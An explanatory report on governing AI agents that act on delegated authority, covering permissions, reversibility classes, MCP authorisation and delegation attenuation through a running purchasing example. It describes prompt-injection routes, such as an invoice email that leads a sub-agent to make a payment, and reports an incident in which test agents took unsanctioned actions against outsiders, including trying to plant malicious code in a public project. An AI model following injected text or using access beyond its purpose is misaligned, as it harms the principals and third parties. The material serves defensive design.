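# Governance layers for AI agents that act on delegated authority: permissions, updates, audit, rollback and disputes

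## What a governance layer for AI agents does

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop. The model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out, observes the result and repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. People and organisations now let agents send messages, change records and spend money on their authority. A governance layer is the rules and systems that determine what each agent may do, control changes, record actions, reverse mistakes and settle disputes.

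### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model without tools only produces text. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user then opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

An agent takes over those steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model plans. A "harness" runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and the results into new input. A "scaffold" adds tools, memory and other services. The harness matters most for governance because the model's output has no outside effect until ordinary software acts on it, and someone can install a check in that software.

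The requests that pass through a governance layer are tool calls. The harness shows the model a list of tools, with each tool's description and arguments. The model writes a structured request, such as a payment with an amount and a payee. The harness sends the request to the outside system and adds the answer to the text that the model reads next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts every such request as a tool call, whether the outside system reads, writes, sends or computes something. It includes harmless-looking reads because they also need permission and their results can influence what the agent does next.

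The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for these connections. A server offers tools, and agents discover and call them in a common format. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them performed actions. The July 2026 version of the protocol tightened its authorisation rules, but a month later *The New MCP Roadmap*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), still listed agent identity and enterprise security among the protocol's priorities.

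### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this report's running example, which is invented, a manager lets a purchasing agent spend up to €10,000 in a month on spare parts from approved suppliers. The agent passes work to sub-agents. One looks up parts in a stock database, another pays through a payment tool, and a third deals with a supplier's own agent.

Parts of this already exist. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues also consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected several agents on purpose outside software development, so the example is somewhat ahead of common practice.

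### Who is acting for whom

In conventional business software, an employee logs in and presses "pay", and the program checks whether that employee may make the payment. With agents, as Surapani and colleagues point out, four different parties can stand behind one action: the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. (A credential is a password, key or token that software presents to prove who it is or what it may do.)

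In the example, the manager asks for replacement bearings, and the purchasing agent picks a seller and a price. The payment software, which holds the company's key to its bank account, sends the bank an instruction with that key attached. The bank can confirm that the key is valid and belongs to the company, but it can't tell from the key whether the seller is on the approved list or whether this month's spending has already reached €10,000.

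Sorting this out requires a vocabulary for the parties. A principal is a person, organisation or agent whose authority someone is using or limiting. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

| Principal | Part in the work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Starts the task and is the source of the authority | The manager |
| Operator | Configures the agent, chooses its tools, sets policy and issues credentials | The company |
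| Orchestrating agent | Breaks the task down, selects tools and hands out work | The purchasing agent |
| Sub-agent | Does a narrower piece of the work, sometimes with its own memory and credentials | The stock, payment and supplier sub-agents |
| Tool endpoint | Carries out the operation | The stock database and the payment tool |

The supplier's agent belongs to a separate hierarchy, with the supplier as its operator. Even inside one company, the layers set the order of authority but not the route that work takes, which can branch between agents and merge again. The top two layers can also conflict, as when a user asks for something the operator's policy forbids, or an operator exposes a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

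The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the first human principal to the agent that finally acts. Authority may stay equal or shrink as it passes down the chain but must never grow, a rule called attenuation. A separate limit, the aggregation bound, caps what several grants or agents may do in total. The purchasing example needs both, because the manager's €10,000 covers all the sub-agents together.

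Authentication checks who is making a request in this chain, while authorisation checks whether that party may take that particular action, for this principal, at that time. If the payment sub-agent presents a genuine token and asks to pay an unapproved seller, authentication succeeds and authorisation should fail.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system can do from what it has the right to do. An agent may perform a task accurately while exceeding its authority, or do damage while staying within its authority if the person who set the limits set them badly. Human delegates often notice when an instruction is ambiguous and ask. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems lack this judgement, so their principals have to state limits more explicitly and software has to enforce them.

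That software has two parts. A decision point applies the policy to a proposed tool call, and an enforcement point lets the call through or stops it. Bucci and Lu write that a common source of failure is assuming that a system will always enforce its configured rules. The model's choice to call a tool cannot replace either part, and Surapani and colleagues treat that choice as a proposal that something outside the model has to judge.

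### The confused deputy

The classic account of a program misusing its authority is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.

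A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for the directory, the operating system let it write to the file, which overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds none good. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in its home directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep updating the list. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Computer security researchers still use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its own authority for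 someone who lacks it.

Tymshare first let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, a single unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have had no capability for them.

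Agents that read untrusted text bring the problem back. Surapani and colleagues trace a case with invoices:

1. A user authorises an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text that asks for a payment.
3. The orchestrating agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent, and the read-only limit on the original task gets lost on the way.
4. The sub-agent presents a valid credential, and the payment service carries out the order.

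The service has authenticated the caller correctly, but it cannot tell that the order came from an email and exceeded what the user allowed. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a document or tool result as an instruction, and here it bypasses authorisation.

Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so its behavior was predictable, and the attacker had to put a file name in the one field that accepted file names. A language model receives instructions and data together as text and may respond differently to the same input. The hostile request can be in any email, web page or tool result that the agent reads, or it can come from another agent. Reid and colleagues describe agents that lack a permission and ask an agent that has it to act for them. This often works because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

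Capabilities remain the most promising structural answer. Surapani and colleagues argue that a strict capability design removes the problem because no component has spare authority that hostile text could exploit, but they found no agent framework that enforces such a design along the whole chain. Their claim also seems too strong for some agents. The purchasing agent has to read suppliers' messages and arrange payments in the same job. It could hold a proper capability for each task and still pay the wrong invoice after reading a malicious message. Narrow capabilities would limit the loss, but another safeguard would have to catch the bad payment.

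### The functions of the layer

Surapani and colleagues set a demanding standard for agents that act for people. Someone should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, the action should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. The work of getting there has seven parts, in roughly this order:

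1. Sort: the operator ranks possible actions by the harm they could do and by whether anyone can undo them.
2. Grant: a principal gives an agent authority for a limited purpose, amount and time, and keeps the power of revocation, which means withdrawing the grant before it expires.
3. Check: an enforcement point holds each tool call until the policy, or in some cases a person, allows it.
4. Change: a reviewer examines new versions of tools, agents and rules before they replace the approved ones.
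5. Record: the software keeps evidence of each action and of the grants behind it.
6. Undo: the operator restores an earlier state, or takes a new action that offsets the first one where restoring is impossible.
7. Contest: people and organisations that an action affects can challenge it and get a decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also lists seven functions but divides the work differently: authority, enforcement, lineage (the record of how data led to an action), evaluation, observability, "budget and breaker", and adaptation. It gives spending limits and automatic cut-offs their own entry but has none for reversal or disputes. That is a serious omission for an agent that pays outside suppliers, because the money will sometimes have gone before anyone notices a mistake.

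### Three governance settings

How much of this an organisation can do alone depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. In "open environments", agents interact without any central authority. They built the scheme from existing research and consultations with industry, so it is more useful for identifying who can act than for judging how well each control works.

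An organisation loses direct control in two steps:

| Control | One organisation governs all | Several share a framework | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | The organisation gives each agent an identity and an accountable owner | Requires a shared identity system | No issuer has standing over all agents |
| Reconstructing events | One party can log the whole chain | Each party logs its own side, and joining the logs requires shared infrastructure | An organisation can rely only on its own logs, unless others volunteer theirs |
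| Stopping agents | The organisation can shut down an agent and all its sub-agents | It can stop its own agents, and the framework may suspend others | It can stop its own agents, and no single party can halt a failure that spreads across platforms |
| Reversing actions | The organisation can return its systems to a saved state | Requires the other side's cooperation, a cancellation period or a dispute process | No agreed procedure exists |
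| Testing the whole system | The organisation can test all the agents together | Requires joint tests | It can test its own agents against simulated opponents |

Reid and colleagues illustrate the first loss with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit. The technical fault lies entirely inside the buyer's company, but the company can't undo the deal alone because the seller now has an agreement. In practice, it has to turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

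An open environment may have no such process. An organisation can still restrict its own agents, cap their spending and treat every counterpart as a possible adversary. It can also adopt voluntary identity standards, but these help only with counterparts that have adopted them too. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the widely trusted issuer that gives websites free, automated certificates.

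The purchasing example can fall into any of the three settings. The stock and payment sub-agents work inside the company, which alone governs them. Dealings with the supplier's agent are federated if the two companies have agreed on rules for them. If the manager dropped "from approved suppliers" and let the agent buy from any seller on the web, the environment would be open, even though the model and the €10,000 were unchanged.

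A company can also move into a different setting without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may misclassify systems they built to deal with human suppliers or customers. If a supplier starts using an agent to communicate with the buyer, the buyer's system then includes an agent that the buyer does not govern and may not know about.

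## Sorting actions by harm and by whether they can be undone

Before anyone writes a permission, the operator has to list every tool the agent can reach and rate each one for harm and reversibility.

### Listing the tools

MCP servers supply much of the inventory. The agent's software sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The resulting inventory can be incomplete, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows a server to return its list in pages, show different tools to different credentials, and change the list later. The operator therefore has to request every page, and should repeat the request with each sub-agent's credentials. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so the inventory should also record which server each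 tool comes from.

Some tools never appear in these lists, so the operator has to add them by hand. They may include the harness's own file editor, a shell, which runs any command the agent's computer account allows, and services that a developer has connected directly to the agent.

A tool's description is weak evidence of what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code and found at least one mismatch on 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). Reading the code or trying the tool on test data is worthwhile for any tool that might change something.

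A language model can do the initial sorting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the server. When a new tool appears, a model labels the kind of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effect reaches outsiders. If the model's answer is invalid or its confidence is low, the program asks a person before running the tool. But the model receives only the tool's name, description and schema, so a misleading description can produce a wrong label. The label also doesn't depend on the arguments of individual calls, so payments of €5 and €5,000 are labeled the same.

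### MCP's own hints

MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) chose cautious defaults for missing hints:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, where other tools only add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
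| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | True |

A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so the specification requires client software to distrust hints unless it trusts the server. Many servers also omit hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 1,626 of 2,766 tools had none. Of the 194 servers with tools, 72 provided hints for every tool and 122 provided none.

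Hints also have little effect at present. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect agents to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the software asked a person before running it. An operator can still use hints from its own servers as one input to the inventory. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals to change hints, and has not decided whether a hint should be able to vary between calls.

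A hint on a single tool cannot capture the danger of combining tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Together, these let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain private data. The purchasing agent has all three, since it sees internal stock and price records, reads suppliers' messages and replies to them. The inventory should therefore record these three properties for each agent as well as for each tool.

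### Why severity and reversibility need separate columns

Suppose the stock sub-agent deletes every record in the stock database. The harm is serious because the warehouse can't find parts for an afternoon, but staff then restore the records exactly as they were from a copy saved just before the deletion. Suppose another sub-agent emails a supplier to ask for a price on the wrong size of bearing. Nobody can take back the email, but it does almost no harm.

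Both measures are needed, because the email would rank as the worse mistake on reversibility alone, and a ranking by harm alone would leave out how much the saved copy mattered. Backups and quick detection help with the deletion, while the email hardly needs a remedy.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by impact. It warns that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while overly fine ones are a burden to maintain. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead combines reversibility, the action's reach and the access it gives away into a single severity level. That level suits the paper's purpose of scoring what attacked agents did in tests, but it is less suitable for setting permissions, because the operator cannot tell from it whether to take a backup or lower a spending limit.

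Even reversibility has several parts. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out that deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but a deletion and someone else's update can give different results depending on which comes first. These properties matter when software retries or reverses a call, but assigning each action to one class is a reasonable start for deciding what an agent may do alone.

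### The five reversibility classes

The most developed scheme is in *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint by Waghmare and Sufi. They define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. They also publish a registry that applies the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested autonomy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
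| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
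| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials, system availability and physical things. A person may still authorise an R4 action.

Exact restoration, which R1 promises, has three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
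2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy the first condition but neither of the others. Trofimov and Novikov give a case in which the third fails. A company withdraws an offer after the supplier who received it has already acted on it, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did.

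Under the third condition, a tool that exists to deliver content to outsiders belongs in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. An operator may lower other classifications for its own systems if it records a reason, but it may never lower the classification of a disclosure. However, a tool that changes a record and incidentally notifies someone takes the class of the change. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between these tools and disclosure tools needs clearer guidance.

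A tool with several effects takes the class of its worst one. Rules about arguments can lower the class for a particular call, but only if the call matches a narrow form that someone has identified as safer. A database query that begins with SELECT can still call a function that changes data, so the first word is not enough to classify the query as a read. Any tool that the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4, unless a trusted server has supplied hints for it.

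An operator can also move a tool to R1 by saving the earlier state before every call. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class. The classifier checks only that the deployment has confirmed the save, and the operator is responsible for making a usable copy. The preprint's experiments with files, Git and databases showed that restoring a copy can erase later work.

### How far to trust the labels

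Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI help and still call its labels drafts. The counts therefore reflect judgements about a chosen set of tools and don't measure how often tools in general are irreversible. Still, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the strictest class, so an operator who adopts the scheme can expect many actions to fall there.

Their first test compared the registry with MCP's hints, which they converted into classes by a fixed rule. Read-only tools became R0 and tools that deal with outsiders became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. Hints were available for 481 tools, and 118 of those (24.5%) got a different class from the registry's. The hints were stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. The 33 laxer classifications matter more for safety, and they included ten tools that the registry puts in R4 and the hints put in R0.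 No combination of hints can produce R2, because MCP has no way to state that a compensating action exists.

In the second test, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, sampled from all five classes, and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings.

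The review confirmed 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. It moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something and report it afterwards, so wrongly labelling a tool R1 is a serious error. Operators should test R1 labels on their own systems. For example, restoring a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

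The third test examined what a policy built on the classes would have done in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. The policy required checking with a person about every call in R2 to R4. It also included a session guard. Once the agent had read any data, the guard treated a call that could send information out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list.

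The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action. They also counted approval points, meaning calls at which the policy would have asked a person, in 1,209 runs without an attack:

| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
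| Ask about every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The perfect score depends on the choice not to treat web visits as ordinary reads. All 11 extra attacks involved fetching a web page, which can leak data through the address the agent requests. When the analysis treated web visits as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18. The classes also did not reduce interruptions, since the policy asked for approval nine more times than the simple rule about writes. However, the replay left out the budget for R2 actions, which is the part of the scheme most likely to reduce approval requests.

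All the recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Nobody reran the agents with the policy in place, so the replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal or how often a person would approve an attack. None of the three tests shows that the classes reduce harm, so the main argument for using them is that they require an operator to answer the questions behind them.

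### Searching for an inverse action at run time

A class assigned to an action in advance can't account for changing circumstances. An order that is free to cancel at noon might be impossible to cancel by evening. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that, before each call that would change something, looks for a way to undo it.

POLAR combines a hand-written table of how tools undo one another with a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn. For a proposed call, it assembles a sequence of actions that should reverse the effect and scores each step between 0 and 1:

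- A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, the table author's confidence in that entry.
- A step that undoes itself under some condition scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A step that compensates at a cost scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number that stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

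The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a cancellation with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.20, it scores 0.76 and is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau-squared-bench. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the two strongest scored lower than before. In retail, the gate repeatedly blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although they can be what the customer wants. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

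The search itself probably didn't produce the airline gains. In one variant, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet this variant still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent may score better when something stops it from acting. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and the experiment never ran the reverse sequences to see if they worked.

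Run-time search also requires sorting actions in advance, because someone has to write the table. Its real advantage is that it checks current conditions, and an operator could add that check to fixed classes. Nobody has tested that combination yet.

### Simpler schemes

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, has the organisation classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when it writes its policy. Non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation in the policy. Three classes are quicker to apply than five, but they put exact restoration and costly compensation in the same class. Tallam doesn't test the classification itself.

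In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four groups: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, while MCP uses it for calls that are safe to repeat, so an inventory that borrows from both needs to define the word. They also argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, and that only different tools can. If the inventory shows that orders are hard to reverse, the company could ask the supplier for a tool that holds parts for a day before the order becomes final.

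The five classes are the best of these schemes for an inventory because they separate cases that need different safeguards. But their rule for R4 is too strict on its own for an agent that deals with outsiders, since a person would have to approve every email to a supplier. Under Tallam's requirement, a company can avoid this by authorising mild R4 actions in writing, within narrow limits.

### Six purchasing actions

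The result of the sorting should be a table that names who decided what. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes such a record for security teams and notes that the same columns suit agents that pay invoices. For each workflow it records the agent's autonomy for each kind of action, the accountable person, the point at which someone can intervene, the remaining risk, and the events or date that reopen the decision. A shorter version for the purchasing agent, with invented details, gives each action its own row:

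| Action | Severity | Class | Autonomy | Responsible person | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up stock and past prices | Low | R0 | Acts alone | Warehouse manager | 31 December 2027 |
| Reserve a part in the company's stock database | Low | R1 | Acts, then notifies | Warehouse manager | 30 June 2027 |
| Ask an approved supplier for a quote | Low | R4 | Acts alone under a written exception | Purchasing manager | 31 March 2027 |
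| Order from an approved supplier that accepts cancellations for a fixed fee | Medium | R2 | Acts within the €10,000 monthly budget | Purchasing manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | High | R3 | Asks each time | Finance manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Add a supplier to the approved list | High | R3 | Drafts a proposal, and a person makes the change | Head of procurement | 31 March 2027 |

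Severity changed the suggested autonomy in two rows. A request for a quote is irreversible but mild, so the company lets the agent send one without asking. The agent must use a fixed template containing only a part number and quantity, because a hostile message could use free text to draw out private data, and it may write only to listed addresses. Adding a supplier is a reversible database change, but it gives the agent another party it may pay, so the company is stricter than R3 requires.

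The classes given to orders and payments are debatable. An order also discloses information to the supplier, so a strict reader of the disclosure rule would put it in R4. R2 is reasonable if that information is incidental to the purchase and the cancellation fee limits the cost. Without cancellation terms, recovery would depend on the supplier's agreement, which makes the order R3. Classing payments as R3 assumes that an approved supplier would return a mistaken transfer through its accounts department. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, which is the safer assumption when the recipient is unknown.

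The table has no effect until someone turns each row into a software setting or a manual check. Its classifications also depend on facts that can change before a row expires. For example, if the company connects its stock database to its suppliers so that they see every reservation, the second row stops being R1 that day.

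## Granting authority and passing it down a chain of agents

To enforce the purchasing table's row on orders, the company has to write the grant in a form that software can compare with a proposed tool call. Surapani and colleagues call such a record an authorisation envelope. It sets out the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate. The purchasing agent's envelope could look like this:

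| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source of authority | The purchasing manager |
| Operation | Place an order |
| Objects | Spare parts |
| Recipients | Suppliers A, B and C |
| Total | €10,000 in March 2027 |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Delegation | Up to two further hops |

People usually give agents much less than this. An instruction like "Restock the bearings" states a goal, and the agent works out the operations itself. If nobody writes the envelope, the agent can do whatever its credentials allow.

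### Five ways to give an agent authority

The quickest way to give an agent authority is to share the manager's password or an API key, which is a secret string that a service accepts as proof of permission. The agent can then do everything the password or key allows. The service can't distinguish the agent from a thief who copied either one, and the company can't cut off the agent without cutting off everyone else who uses the same password or key.

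A company can instead give the agent its own identity and a role, such as "parts buyer". The company can then see in its logs which agent acted, and can suspend that agent separately. But every parts buyer gets the same permissions whatever the task, and the identity doesn't show whom the agent is working for. AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, treats agents as software workloads with delegated authority. According to Surapani and colleagues, it stresses that the user's context must also be preserved. They also warn that burdensome registration encourages staff to run unregistered agents on shared keys, so registering an agent has to be easy.

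OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program act for a person without the person's password. The manager approves a request at an authorisation server, which issues the agent a token with a lifetime and a list of scopes, such as `orders:write`. That scope can't include the supplier list or the purpose of the order. The Rich Authorization Requests extension adds structured details about a transaction, and the token exchange extension lets a service obtain a new token to act for the same user at the next service. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents can't change after it is issued and that a long chain of agents needs nested tokens.

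Capability tokens let the holder narrow them. The best-known kind is the macaroon, which carries a list of restrictions and a code that protects the list. Someone who adds the restriction "supplier A only" computes a new code from the old one:

new code = H(old code, "supplier A only")

H is a keyed function that nobody can run backwards. The holder passes on only the new code, so the recipient can add restrictions but can't remove any. The issuer knows the original key, so it can check the code by recomputing the sequence. The purchasing agent could therefore prepare a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting a central server. However, the service that checks the token must understand a restriction to enforce it. The cryptography also doesn't fix a token that is too broad, such as one for "the email service".

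Relationship-based rules use a shared record of facts such as "the manager controls this budget" and "the purchasing agent acts for the manager". Software grants access if it finds a valid path of relationships between the agent and the resource. Deleting one relationship removes every permission that depended on it. The rules can't be used to check whether a series of permitted steps still serves the original purpose, and every enforcement point must be able to read the record.

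No method on its own covers the purchasing envelope:

| Method | Supplier list | €10,000 total | Link to the manager | Narrower grant for a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password or key | No | No | No separate record of the agent | No |
| Own identity with a role | Only through special roles | No | No | Requires another role |
| OAuth token | With structured details | No, only an amount per token | Yes, and partly along a chain | From the authorisation server |
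| Capability token | Yes, as a restriction | No, only an amount per token | If the token records each step | From the holder |
| Relationship-based rules | Yes | No | Yes | Through a new relationship |

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining mechanisms. The company might use a workload identity to recognise the agent's software, a short-lived delegated token for the task, and a proof of possession, which makes the token useless without a private key. The proof protects against token theft but not against prompt injection, because an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email still holds the right key.

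### Authorisation in the current MCP specification

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for authorisation. The July 2026 version of its *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorisation optional and sets rules for servers that agents reach over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should instead take credentials from its environment, which can easily be an employee's own key.

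For a protected remote server, the procedure is:

1. The agent's client software sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, says where to find its authorisation details and, ideally, lists the scopes required.
2. The client asks the authorisation server for those scopes and names the MCP server on which it will use the token.
3. The user approves, and the authorisation server issues the token.
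4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was issued for that server.

An MCP server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on. This stops the operator of the stock database from reusing the agent's token at the payment tool. According to the security considerations of Model Context Protocol (2026), binding a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it, but clients must name the intended server whether or not it does.

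Scopes can build up during a long task. When a tool call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server should reply with the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token that covers those scopes and the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through the task. An agent that needed `suppliers:write` once may therefore keep it for the rest of the job. This weakens least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its current work requires. It doesn't break attenuation if the user approves each increase, since the extra authority comes from the user. Using a separate token for each task would limit the buildup.

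The July version made six changes to authorisation, including stricter checks on which authorisation server sent a response and clearer guidance on renewing tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that all six apply established OAuth practice and introduce no new authorisation concept. The changes therefore leave the limits of scopes in place.

Companies with many MCP servers can move part of the decision to their identity provider, the system through which staff sign in. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft from March, specifies how an application can use an employee's sign-in to obtain a token for another company's service. In the MCP version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the identity provider signs a short-lived statement that a specific user may reach a specific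 MCP server through a specific client. Granados reports that the extension is stable and uses employees' existing roles and group memberships. This is better than asking each employee to approve each server, but it only controls who can reach the ordering server. Something else still has to check the supplier and the amount.

### When access exceeds its purpose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools. This access also let them contact strangers and post on public websites. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected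 it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents used the access the institute had given them in ways it had not intended, without breaking out of their isolated test machines. The software did not limit that access to downloading tools.

Excess access was one of several causes. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, but the case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on that estimate. AISI is adding finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access in each evaluation. Likewise, a sub-agent that orders from three suppliers should have web access only to those suppliers' ordering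 systems.

### Attenuation through three hops

Attenuation has a simple formal definition. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions that the first principal may authorise, and let *R*ᵢ be the set requested at hop *i*. What the delegate receives is the intersection of the request and what the delegator holds:

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ

After *n* hops, the last agent holds *A*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ. Later agents can't gain anything that was missing from an earlier set, however much they request. If each grant has a supplier list, an amount and a date, the intersection of two grants keeps the suppliers on both lists, the lower amount and the earlier date.

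Suppose the manager may order parts and tools from suppliers A, B and C, up to €25,000 a month, until 30 June. The purchasing agent delegates to a supplier sub-agent, which starts a small worker agent to place one order:

| Hop | Request | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | Parts from A, B or C; €10,000; until 31 March | Parts from A, B or C; €10,000; until 31 March |
| Purchasing agent to supplier sub-agent | Parts from A or D; €4,000; until 20 March | Parts from A; €4,000; until 20 March |
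| Supplier sub-agent to worker | Parts from A; €5,000; until 15 April | Parts from A; €4,000; until 20 March |

The second hop excludes supplier D because the purchasing agent had no authority to order from D. The worker asks for more money and time than its delegator has, but does not get the extra money or time.

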